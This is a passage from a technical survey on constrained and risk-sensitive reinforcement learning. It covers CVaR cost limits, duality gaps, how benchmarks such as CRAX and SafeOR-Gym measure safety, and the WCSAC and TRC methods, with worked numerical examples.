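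The averaging step does not hold under a CVaR limit on total cost, as an example in GuardedMaze shows. With a guard probability of 0.15, an agent that always uses the long path has a CVaR of 4, one unit below the budget, so it can occasionally take the short path. If it does so with a small probability q, CVaR-0.05 is 4 + 48q, so q can be at most 1/48. The best return within the limit is −10 + 16/48, or about −9.67.

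With a multiplier of λ = 1 on CVaR, the short path scores 6 − (20 − 5) = −9 and the long path scores −10 − (4 − 5) = −9. The best permitted policy, the 1-in-48 mixture, scores only −9.67. The short path scores highest at lower λ and the long path at higher λ, so the mixture is not the best at any λ. D* is −9, which leaves a duality gap of about 0.67.

In this example, always taking the long path loses only a third of a point of return, but the multiplier λ has no stable value. When the agent takes the long path, CVaR is below the budget and λ falls until the short path looks better. CVaR then jumps to 20, and λ rises again. An expected-cost limit avoids this problem because when two policies tie at some λ, all their mixtures tie with them, and one of those mixtures can meet the budget exactly.

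Lee and colleagues recover duality for optimised certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. They first hold the threshold η fixed, so the constraint applies to an ordinary expectation and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues holds. They then search for the best η in an outer loop. In the maze, with η fixed at 4, the constrained quantity is 4 + 0.15 × 16 / 0.05 = 52 for the short path and 4 for the long path. At λ = 1/3, both paths score −9.67, which equals the best return within the limit, so there is no duality gap.

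The result depends on the order of the search. Chow and colleagues search for the threshold and the policy together, inside the search for λ, and prove that their method converges to a locally optimal policy. Lee and colleagues object that such work does not establish a meaningful relation between the Lagrangian problem and the original one.

Their result requires Slater's condition to hold for a range of thresholds around the best one. That range isn't known in advance, so in practice they search heuristically, and they leave open whether full duality holds without such conditions. Their CVaR also covers the worst time steps rather than the worst episodes. If each violation costs 1 and episodes last 1,000 steps, then without discounting, a policy with 100 violations in one episode out of ten and none in the rest has the same share of costly steps as a policy with ten violations in every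 episode, so a limit on the worst steps can't distinguish them.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) reports that the duality gap may also be nonzero when limits must hold under the worst model in a set.

### Why the best action can depend on past cost

An agent that ignores its past cost can lose much of its return under a CVaR limit on total cost. For example, a robot might reach the same doorway halfway through every episode. By then, it has incurred an unavoidable cost of 20 in half of the episodes and none in the rest. It can take a shortcut, which adds 20 to the total cost and earns extra reward, or a detour, which adds no cost. The CVaR limit is 25 and α is 0.1.

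Under an expected-cost limit, past cost makes no difference. If the robot takes the shortcut in a fraction f of episodes, its mean cost is 10 + 20f. It can use the shortcut in any three-quarters of episodes.

Under the CVaR limit, a robot that remembers its cost so far can take the shortcut whenever that cost is zero. Every episode then costs 20, and the robot gets the extra reward in half of them. A robot without this memory has to take the shortcut with the same probability, q, whether its cost so far is zero or 20, so a fraction q/2 of its episodes cost 40. For small q, its CVaR-0.1 is 20 + 100q, so it can take the shortcut in only 5 per cent of episodes.

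Bäuerle and Ott show what an agent must remember to minimise CVaR. For a fixed threshold η, the agent minimises the expected amount by which total cost exceeds η. After each step, it subtracts the cost just incurred from the threshold and, if the problem uses discounting, divides the remainder by γ. The best action depends only on the current state and this remaining threshold, plus the time left if the episode has a fixed length.

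The remaining threshold also determines how much further cost matters. While the total is sure to stay below η, extra cost adds nothing to the constrained quantity. Once the total has passed η, each further unit of cost is multiplied by 1/α, which is 10 when α = 0.1.

A plan that minimises CVaR from the start may look wasteful later. In an example by Bäuerle and Ott, the first step leads half the time to a state where a cost of 1 follows. Otherwise, the agent returns to its starting state and chooses between a free action and one that costs 0.5. At α = 0.5, both choices give the same CVaR from the start, because the episodes with a cost of 1 already fill the worst half. An agent that recalculates after returning to the starting state will always prefer the free action. This is called time inconsistency. In a constrained task, the agent can therefore accept extra cost in its better episodes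 in exchange for reward.

Later work still relies on tracking past totals. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) shows that a policy for a quantile criterion must account for the reward already collected, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds accumulated cost to the state. Another method uses a different formula for CVaR and tracks a risk level that changes from step to step. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why this method can miscalculate a policy's CVaR and gives a task in which no single policy is best at every initial risk level.

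McCarthy and colleagues define a policy as a rule that uses only the current state. This restriction doesn't reduce return in GuardedMaze, because the agent chooses its path before it incurs any cost. It could reduce return considerably in a navigation task where hazards come one after another.

### Can a new cost function or a lower average budget remove the conflict?

A designer who prefers the expected-cost limit for its simpler theory can make the agent more careful by changing the cost function, but the change may have to be large. In GuardedMaze with a guard probability of 0.15, increasing the guard cost from 20 to 40 raises the short path's mean cost to 7.7, which is over budget. The agent can still take the short path in 27 per cent of episodes and the long path in the rest, for a mean cost of 5. CVaR-0.05, measured with the original costs, is then about 17. The guard cost has to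 reach about 335 before the expected-cost limit restricts the agent to taking the short path in one episode in 48.

An exact redesign does exist. For the right η, a CVaR limit is equivalent to an expected-cost limit on the quantity from the minimisation formula:

η + max(Z − η, 0) / α.

Chow and colleagues use this form, adding the running cost to the state and penalizing the excess over η at the end of the episode. The right η is the VaR of the best policy, which is unknown until that policy is found, so training has to search for η.

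The mean of a simpler cost function, based only on the current state and action, cannot always distinguish policies that differ in worst-case cost. Suppose one robot at the doorway takes the shortcut only when it has incurred no cost, and another takes it at random half the time. Both use the shortcut in half of their episodes, and each state is visited as often by one robot as by the other, so any cost function of this kind gives them the same mean. With the original costs, the first robot always has a total of 20, while the second reaches 40 in a quarter of its episodes, so their CVaR-0.1 values are 20 and 40.

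Even the exact redesign does not remove the conflict with reward. It permits the same policies as the CVaR limit, so the short path is still unacceptable and the best return is the same. The redesign may, however, make the problem easier to solve.

Lowering the average budget is simpler, but it cannot select the long path in the 0.10 version of GuardedMaze. The short path has a mean cost of 3.8 and the long path has a mean cost of 4, so any average budget that rules out the short path also rules out the long one.

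In the 0.15 version, an average budget between 4 and 4.7 allows the long path but doesn't let the agent take the short path every time. With the returns assumed earlier and a budget of 4, the agent does best by taking the short path in 85 per cent of episodes and standing still in the rest. This earns 0.3, compared with −10 for the long path, but CVaR-0.05 is still 20. CVaR falls to the limit of 5 only when the average budget is cut to about 0.26. The agent then stands still in 17 of 18 episodes and earns −29.9, although it could earn −9.67 under the CVaR limit alone. The 0.26 budget is close to αd = 0.25, which guarantees the CVaR limit for any distribution of non-negative costs.

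The result depends on how much reward the long, safe path earns. If that path took only 14 steps, it would earn 2, and an agent with an average budget of 4 would choose it. The budget would still need careful tuning, because a budget of 4.1 would let the agent take the short path in one episode out of seven, raising CVaR-0.05 to about 11. Experiments described later test whether lowering the average budget works on larger tasks, where the right budget can't be calculated in advance.

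## How the trade-off is measured

Most experiments in constrained reinforcement learning summarise a method by its mean return and mean episodic cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) follow the usual procedure in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks. They train each method ten times with different random seeds, run each final policy for 128 episodes and average the results. They count a method as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25.

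### Averages over episodes and seeds

Averaging over episodes hides the costly ones, as the 90/10 policy showed, and averaging over seeds can hide whole training runs that exceed the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAC-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 20.23 on Hopper over five seeds, within the budget of 25, but the standard deviation is 28.47. If all five runs had cost between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not have been higher than about 11, so at least one run must have gone over budget.

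Averaging CVaR over training runs can also hide a costly run. Suppose two runs produce policies that never incur cost, and a third produces a policy that costs 75 in every episode. The average of the three CVaR-0.1 values is 25, but CVaR-0.1 over all the episodes is 75. Tetteh and Fleming average CVaR over runs in their tables, but they call a method safe only if every run is within budget.

The precision of a measured score also depends on the number of seeds. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a final score was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was misleadingly narrow, narrower even than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to produce similar scores.

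### Violations that cancel during training

Averaging over the policies produced during training can also hide violations. This matters most when the agent learns on a real machine, where every intermediate policy can do damage. Theoretical work has usually summed C_k − d over training episodes, where C_k is the expected cost of the policy used in episode k and d is the budget, so a policy below budget offsets one above it. If the expected cost alternates between 5 and 45 and the budget is 25, the sum returns to zero every two episodes, although every second policy is 20 over budget.

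In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) instead study the sum of max(C_k − d, 0), which they call strong regret for the constraint. In the example, this sum grows by 20 every two episodes. They point out that the Lagrangian method's swings above and below the budget can cause such cancellation. The standard theory guarantees good average behaviour for a policy drawn at random from the whole series, but the last policy may still be unsafe.

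Müller and colleagues tested this on small, randomly generated problems in which reward conflicted with the constraint. The standard method went on violating the constraint for as long as training lasted. A larger step size made the swings faster but no smaller. Their own method rewards varied actions and shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where τ sets the strength of the shrinkage and Ĉ is now an estimate of the current policy's expected cost. This damped the swings, and the policies settled close to the best safe one.

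They also prove that the strong violation grows no faster than about K^0.93 over K episodes. This guarantee is weak in practice because, ignoring constants, it still allows about 380,000 violations of one unit or more in a million episodes. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduce the growth to about √K, or 1,000 such violations in a million episodes. Their method sets the multiplier to a large fixed value when an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost exceeds the budget, and to zero otherwise. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a bound without cancellation for an agent that chooses among controllers.

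Strong violation still uses each policy's expected cost. An agent that followed the 90/10 policy throughout training would have a strong violation of zero, because the policy's mean cost of 10 is within budget. Summing max(Z − d, 0) over the actual episode costs would instead give an average violation of 7.5 per episode.

### Training cost, final cost and discounting

A method can finish within budget after exceeding it for much of training. Yu and colleagues report a final mean cost of 22.46 for PPO-Lagrangian on Ant. When they reran it with more detailed logging, cost exceeded the budget in 38.7 per cent of the recorded updates. Their own method, which recalculates the multiplier from each batch of episodes, reduced this to 6.7 per cent with almost the same final return.

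For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues measure the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the budget, without letting low costs offset high ones. One of their methods, P3O, raises its penalty on cost while the agent is over budget and lowers it otherwise. P3O learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks but had the largest violations. On a task where a humanoid must run below a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the entire budget, although its final cost was 19.3. Whether this overshoot matters depends on where training takes place, since it harms nobody in a simulator.

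Training logs are also an unreliable guide to the final policy. During training, the agent usually samples its actions at random, whereas Tetteh and Fleming evaluate each policy using its mean action. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine industrial planning problems, compares results from the end of training with those from separate evaluation episodes and flags any gap that exceeds both 100 units and 30 per cent. P3O's cost showed such a gap on the inventory, maintenance and blending problems.

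Training on discounted totals and evaluating on undiscounted ones can also hide violations. Suppose a robot incurs no cost in the first 500 steps of an episode and a cost of 1 at each of the remaining 500. Its episodic cost is 500, which is 20 times a budget of 25. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost from the start is only 0.65, so comparing even a perfect critic's prediction with the budget would not reveal the violation. Checking whether a policy meets a limit on undiscounted cost requires the undiscounted totals of complete episodes.

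### Comparing policies on two quantities

The simplest way to compare policies is to discard those whose cost exceeds the budget and rank the rest by return. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark of six tasks in the video game Doom, uses this rule to highlight the best result. CRAX includes a count of "wins" based on a similar rule.

The rule follows directly from the constrained problem, but small differences in cost near the budget can decide the winner. On the easiest navigation task in CRAX, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS was disqualified for exceeding the budget by 0.1. In a shorter experiment with the same settings and three seeds, it earned 36.8 at a cost of 24.8 and would have beaten PPO-Lagrangian.

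A policy that does nothing is often safe, so counting how often a method stays within budget doesn't show how well it performs the task. When a six-legged robot had to walk with two feet off the ground, FOCOPS had a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 1.6, while P3O had a reward of 16.6 and a cost of 12.1, and both count as safe. Across all 24 combinations of task and difficulty in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96 per cent but had the highest safe return in only two. Unconstrained PPO also had the highest safe return in two, because it happened to stay within budget on those tasks.

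A Pareto comparison keeps return and cost separate. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy in the comparison improves one without worsening the other. The efficient policies form the Pareto front, which shows how much return is lost with each reduction in cost. Researchers can trace the front by training with several cost budgets. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. This matches the theory for expected cost, which predicts that the best return is a concave function of the budget. Researchers can also train with a range of fixed multipliers, but when cost is measured by CVaR, this can miss the best permitted policy, as in GuardedMaze.

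A Pareto-efficient policy can still exceed its cost budget. Ramanujam and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in four environments but met the budget in only two of them.

To choose among efficient methods, they use a scalar score:

S = wR̃ − (1 − w)C̃.

Here R̃ and C̃ are return and cost, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 within an environment, and w is the weight on return. The following example uses a budget of 25 and rescales return and cost across all three methods.

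| Method | Return | Cost | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| X | 10 | 100 | −0.60 | −0.40 |

Changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 puts B ahead of A, although B's cost is more than twice the budget. The rescaling can have the same effect. If X's cost were 420 instead of 100, B's score at w = 0.4 would rise to 0.34 and A's would stay at 0.20. B would then win because an unrelated method had become worse. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and favour methods with high reward. They try 101 evenly spaced weights and pick the method that wins over the largest range. This avoids choosing a single weight, but the score still doesn't depend on the budget.

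Tetteh and Fleming prefer to compare the tail costs of policies with similar mean returns on the same task, which they call comparison at held return. A policy then gets no credit for lowering its cost by abandoning the task. They set no threshold for how close the returns must be, because reward scales vary between tasks. The comparison also requires policies with overlapping returns, and such policies may not exist.

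None of these comparisons separates the effect of the constraint method from the effect of its tuning. In CRAX's box-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 25.3 with the default settings, against 50.3 for FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered PPO's clipping parameter, which limits how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian's return rose to 81.2, and its cost hardly changed. With the default settings alone, FOCOPS would have seemed to handle the constraint better.

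### Estimating CVaR from a sample of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming estimate CVaR-0.1 by running a policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs. With 128 episodes, the worst tenth is 12.8 episodes, so the exact formula counts the 12 highest costs in full and gives the 13th a weight of 0.8.

Ten values are too few for a reliable estimate when the worst events are rare. Suppose a robot has a one-in-200 chance of getting stuck in a hazard zone for a whole episode, at a cost of 1,000, and otherwise incurs no cost. The true CVaR-0.1 is 0.005 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 50, twice the usual budget. The probability that 100 episodes include no such event is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent. In that case, the estimate is zero and the policy looks safe. One event gives an estimate of 100 and two give 200, so no sample of 100 episodes can produce an estimate close to 50.

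The estimate also tends to be slightly low. The minimisation formula for CVaR uses the threshold η that gives the lowest value on the recorded episodes, so on average the result is at or below the true CVaR. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the true CVaR-0.1 is 95. The estimate averages 94.6 with 100 episodes and 90.9 with ten, where it is the highest cost recorded.

Tetteh and Fleming use random seed 1000 + i for evaluation episode i of every policy, so all policies within a task face the same 100 starting conditions. This makes comparisons between them fairer, but if those conditions omit a rare and dangerous layout, no policy will be tested on it.

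A confidence bound shows how high the true CVaR could plausibly be. One such bound follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics. Let n be the number of episodes and b the highest cost that an episode can have. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share of episodes below any given cost falls short of the recorded share by at most ε, where ε is about 1.22/√n. The worst distribution consistent with this takes a fraction ε of the cheapest episodes and raises their cost to b. Therefore, if ε is less than α:

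CVaR_α(Z) ≤ (εb + T) / α.

T is the part of the mean that comes from the most costly α − ε fraction of the recorded episodes. If ε is at least α, the bound is b.

With 100 episodes, ε is 0.12. Because this is more than 0.1, the bound on CVaR-0.1 equals the maximum possible cost, b, regardless of the recorded costs. If b is 1,000, proving a CVaR-0.1 of at most 25 in this way would take about 240,000 episodes, even if every recorded cost were zero.

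A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound when a policy incurs no cost in any sampled episode. If more than 0.25 per cent of its episodes had any cost, the chance of seeing 1,200 in a row without cost would be below 5 per cent. After 1,200 cost-free episodes, the mean cost is therefore at most 0.0025 × 1,000 = 2.5, with 95 per cent confidence. CVaR-0.1 is at most ten times the mean, so it is at most 25. This argument could work for a running robot that stays below its speed limit, but not for a navigating robot that regularly crosses hazard zones.

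Both bounds require independent episodes from one fixed policy. Researchers must choose that policy before they see the episodes, because picking the best of many policies on the same data favours policies that did well by chance. The bounds also require a known maximum cost. Without one, no number of episodes can rule out an event too rare to appear in the sample but costly enough to push CVaR over any budget.

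### What recent benchmarks report

The three benchmarks introduced in this section all judge safety by mean cost.

| Benchmark | Data behind each score | Test of safety | Main summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAX | Ten seeds, 128 episodes per policy | Mean cost below 25 | Number of wins and percentage of tasks within budget |
| HASARD | Five seeds, last ten data points of each run | Mean cost within 5 or 50, depending on the task | Highest return within budget |
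| SafeOR-Gym | Ten evaluation episodes | Mean cost within 25 | Number of environments where a method is feasible, near-optimal, Pareto-efficient or best |

The main text of *CRAX* describes 128 evaluation episodes, but an appendix states that the reported values come from training episodes. *CRAX* also uses the same cost budget of 25 for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps, so the permitted cost per step varies tenfold between tasks.

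PPO-PID is a version of PPO-Lagrangian whose multiplier also reacts directly to the current violation and to the trend in cost. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues describe it as consistently meeting the constraints. In the scores, which Yu and colleagues reproduce, it goes over budget in nine of 18 settings, though never by more than 5 per cent. The description is reasonable if small violations are acceptable, but under a strict cutoff PPO-PID would fail in half the settings.

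Unlike most robot benchmarks, SafeOR-Gym includes deterministic problems that conventional optimisation software can solve exactly, so Ramanujam and colleagues know the best return possible without breaking any constraint. They call a result reasonably optimal if its reward is within 35 per cent of that figure and its cost is below 25. TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit in five environments, but its results were reasonably optimal in only three. In the other two, it gave up more return than the constraints required.

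None of the three benchmarks includes a tail statistic in its main comparison. Computing time is not a serious obstacle to adding one. At CRAX's top speed of about a million steps per second, 1,200 navigation episodes of 1,000 steps would take just over a second to simulate and would add about 0.2 per cent to the 500 million steps used to train each policy.

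## Constraining the tail of the cost distribution

An ordinary Lagrangian method compares average cost with the budget. The most direct way to limit the tail is to replace the average with CVaR, both when updating the policy and when adjusting the multiplier. This requires estimating CVaR for each action the agent might take, and a critic that predicts only the mean cost cannot do this. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão et al., 2021) therefore trains the critic to predict a distribution of costs.

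### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) is SAC-Lagrangian with a different cost critic. For each state s and action a, the critic describes the distribution of the discounted cost still to come. The method then computes Γ(s, a), the CVaR of that distribution at risk level α. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the method stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state in a buffer.
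2. The method draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the cost critic and two reward critics. It relies on the lower of the two reward predictions, to avoid overestimating reward.
3. It updates the policy to favour actions with a high value of Q(s, a) − λΓ(s, a), where Q is the predicted future reward. As in SAC, varied actions earn a bonus.
4. It raises λ if the average of Γ over the batch is above the budget, and lowers λ if the average is below.

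At α = 1, Γ is the expected cost, so the method limits the mean. At α = 0.1, the penalty on an action depends on the worst tenth of the outcomes that could follow it. Yang and colleagues usually give the multiplier λ a higher learning rate than the other parameters, because the policy takes too long to become safe if λ adapts slowly.

### A Gaussian cost critic

The 2021 version assumes that future cost follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution. One network predicts its mean, Q_c, and another its variance, V. CVaR then has a closed formula:

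Γ(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] √V(s, a).

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability α. The factor in brackets is 0 at α = 1, about 0.80 at α = 0.5 and about 1.75 at α = 0.1, so the estimate of CVaR-0.1 is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations.

Both networks learn from one step at a time. Let c be the cost of the current step, and s′ and a′ the next state and action. The predictions should satisfy:

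Q_c(s, a) = c + γE[Q_c(s′, a′)]

V(s, a) = γ²(E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_c(s′, a′)]).

The second equation is a shorter equivalent of the one in the paper. It adds the uncertainty that will remain after the next step to the uncertainty about where that step will lead. Both equations hold for any distribution, and the Gaussian assumption is needed only to convert the mean and variance into CVaR.

Yang and colleagues first tested this version on a point robot with one fixed goal and one fixed hazard zone. They trained each method with three seeds, ran 100 evaluation episodes per seed and set a budget of 15.

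| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR-0.5 | CVaR-0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on mean cost, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged more than nine times that limit. Their average cost was also far higher than that of the worst tenth under unconstrained SAC. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 kept CVaR-0.1 within 15, and it had the lowest return in the table.

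WCSAC did not always get a lower return than SAC-Lagrangian. At α = 0.9, it had a higher return and did better on every measure of cost, though with only three seeds, one poor SAC-Lagrangian run could explain the difference. WCSAC was also more conservative than the cost limit required. At α = 0.5, its CVaR-0.5 was 3.6, less than a quarter of the limit.

A mean and a variance don't determine the tail. The 90/10 policy, which costs 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten, has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The Gaussian formula gives a CVaR-0.1 of about 63, but the true value is 100. A Gaussian with this mean and variance spreads cost smoothly around 10, partly below zero, whereas the policy's actual costs are all either 0 or 100.

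For a general cost distribution, CVaR can be as high as the mean plus √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations. At α = 0.1 that factor is 3, and the 90/10 policy reaches this maximum. The Gaussian formula can also overestimate CVaR. For the same policy, it gives a CVaR-0.5 of about 34, when the true value is 20.

### A quantile cost critic

In their follow-up paper, Yang and colleagues add a critic that assumes no particular shape for the cost distribution. The critic, an implicit quantile network (IQN), takes a state s, an action a and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and predicts Z_τ(s, a), the τ-quantile of the discounted future cost. At τ = 0.9, for example, the correct prediction is the cost that 90 per cent of outcomes do not exceed.

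For each stored step, training draws two random fractions, τ and τ′, and computes an error:

e = c + γZ_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a).

The loss is τ|e| when the error e is positive, meaning the prediction was too low, and (1 − τ)|e| when e is negative. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when the prediction is the 90 per cent quantile. In practice, the method squares small errors to make training easier, but Yang and colleagues warn that this may bias the learned distribution.

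To estimate CVaR, the method draws K fractions at random from the top α of the range and averages the predictions:

Γ(s, a) ≈ (1/K) Σ Z_τk(s, a), with each τk drawn uniformly from [1 − α, 1].

For undiscounted costs distributed like those of the 90/10 policy, a perfect quantile critic predicts 100 at every fraction above 0.9 and zero below it. The estimate is then correctly 100 at α = 0.1 and, with enough draws, correctly 20 at α = 0.5.

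An imperfect critic is less reliable at stricter risk levels. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. If δ is 5, the estimate could be off by up to about 7 at α = 0.5 and 16 at α = 0.1. The theorem gives no figure for δ, which may be large when costly events are too rare for the critic to learn from.

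### The spy game

Yang and colleagues compared the two critics on a toy problem about spies. On each mission, a spy chooses a level of risk between 0 and 1. A riskier mission yields more information, which is the reward, but leaves more traces, which are the cost. In the Spy-Unimodal version, every spy completes 100 missions, so total cost is close to Gaussian. In Spy-Bimodal, spies retire after five missions unless their average reward exceeds 0.15, so the cost distribution has one peak for spies who retire early and another for those who continue.

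After training, Yang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. In Spy-Unimodal, the policies trained with the quantile and Gaussian critics met their limits at every risk level. In Spy-Bimodal, where the budget was 15, both roughly met it at α = 1, but only the quantile critic's policy kept CVaR-0.1 within the budget at α = 0.1. The Gaussian critic's policies met their limits only when α was about 0.7 or more. In both games, returns fell as the risk level became stricter.

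Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to an underestimated tail, but the rules of the game suggest this is only part of the explanation. A spy who takes no risk still passes a single five-mission test about 78 per cent of the time, and taking more risk only improves the odds, so early retirement should be the smaller peak. If 80 spies in 100 cost 15 each and the other 20 cost nothing, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 6. The Gaussian formula then gives a CVaR-0.1 of 22.5, but the true value is 15. This overestimate would make the agent too careful. The networks may also have learned the mean or variance badly.

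### Results on navigation tasks

The main experiments used two Safety Gym tasks with a cost budget of 25. Yang and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds for 4.5 million steps, then ran 100 evaluation episodes per seed. They measured CVaR-0.5 as the average cost of the worst 500 of the 1,000 episodes.

| Method | PointGoal: return | Mean cost | CVaR-0.5 | CarButton: return | Mean cost | CVaR-0.5 |
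|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| CPO | 21.5 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 80.2 | 116.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.45 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| Gaussian WCSAC, α = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile WCSAC, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.40 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
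| Quantile WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.64 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile version at α = 0.5 kept CVaR-0.5, the average cost of the worst half of episodes, at or below 25 on both tasks. Compared with the same critic at α = 1, it cut CVaR-0.5 by 21 per cent on PointGoal and 38 per cent on CarButton, but return also fell, by 40 and 54 per cent respectively.

Most of the loss in return came from limiting the mean cost. On PointGoal, limiting the mean with the quantile critic lowered the return from 28.9 to 15.5, and limiting the worst half of the cost distribution lowered it by a further 6.2. On CarButton, the limit on the mean removed 20 of the 21.4 points. An agent with a return of 0.64 on that task has almost stopped pressing buttons, so its low cost is weak evidence that it is good at avoiding danger.

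The experiment also does not show whether a tail limit was necessary. On CarButton, the tail-limited agent had a mean cost of 16, but Yang and colleagues did not train a mean-limited agent with a budget of 16 for comparison. The PointGoal results are better evidence that the tail limit changed the shape of the cost distribution. The gap between the worst half and the overall mean shrank from 5.3 to 1.8, while the mean fell by only 2.6.

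These results also do not establish safety at stricter risk levels. On PointGoal, a mean cost of 20.8 and a CVaR-0.5 of 22.6 imply that the lower-cost half of episodes averaged 19. Every episode in the higher-cost half must have had a cost of at least 19, so CVaR-0.1 was between 22.6 and 37. On CarButton, the same calculation gives a range of 20 to 54. Either policy could therefore have exceeded a budget of 25 on average over its worst tenth of episodes.

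On both tasks, the Gaussian version at α = 0.5 failed to meet even the limit on mean cost. Its multiplier quickly settled at a small value while cost remained high, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the critic's estimate had fallen below the budget although the real cost had not. The Gaussian shape cannot be the only problem, because the method failed in the same way at α = 1, where the variance has no effect on the formula. On a simpler task with one hazard zone and a budget of 8, the Gaussian version at α = 0.5 met its limit and earned more reward than the quantile version.

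### From a critic's estimate to the cost of an episode

The number that WCSAC limits is not the CVaR in these tables. The tables give undiscounted totals for whole episodes, whereas the critic predicts discounted cost from whatever state the agent is in. To compare its prediction with the budget, Yang and colleagues convert the budget for an episode of T steps:

d′ = d(1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ)T).

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the converted budget is 2.5. The formula assumes that cost arrives at the same rate throughout the episode, and the paper acknowledges that it does not.

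Suppose a robot incurs its whole cost during 25 consecutive steps in a hazard zone late in the episode. Its discounted future cost is 22 as it enters the zone, almost nine times the converted budget, but only 0.15 five hundred steps earlier. The average over all 1,000 states is about 2.5, so the conversion works reasonably well for mean cost if the batch samples those states evenly.

Averaging CVaR over states and comparing the result with the converted budget does not work. Suppose the robot always incurs a cost of 100 in one floor layout out of ten and no cost in the others, and its sensors reveal the layout. Once the robot knows the layout, the total cost is certain, so CVaR at each state equals the expected cost. The average over all states is therefore only the discounted equivalent of the mean, about 1. That is below the converted budget of 2.5, so λ falls even though CVaR-0.1 across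 episodes is 100.

In principle, WCSAC limits CVaR at every state, which would rule out the bad layout, but its single multiplier responds to the average over a batch. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, make the same criticism, that WCSAC limits an average of risks instead of the risk of the total cost. In their tests on four Safety Gym tasks, WCSAC's cost hardly changed between α = 1 and α = 0.25, as expected if most of the risk comes from differences between layouts that the robot can see.

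In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) judge whole episodes instead of estimating cost state by state, because they argue that state-level estimates can make a policy too cautious or too aggressive. Their method labels an episode good if it has a high return and a total cost within budget, and bad if it has a low return or exceeds the budget. It then trains the policy to imitate the good episodes and avoid the bad ones.

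This method had the highest return of the safe methods on six Safety Gym tasks when it started from a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian. Its labels resemble a chance constraint more than a CVaR constraint, because they don't depend on how far an episode exceeds the budget. The method needs good episodes to imitate, and Hoang and colleagues expect it to fail where the constraint is too strict for the policy to produce any.

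### Trust-region methods

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) keeps the Gaussian formula but applies it to the discounted cost from the start of an episode. It uses critics to estimate the mean of this cost and the mean of its square over all starting states, which give the variance. In the example with one bad layout in ten, this variance includes the difference in cost between layouts, which WCSAC misses.

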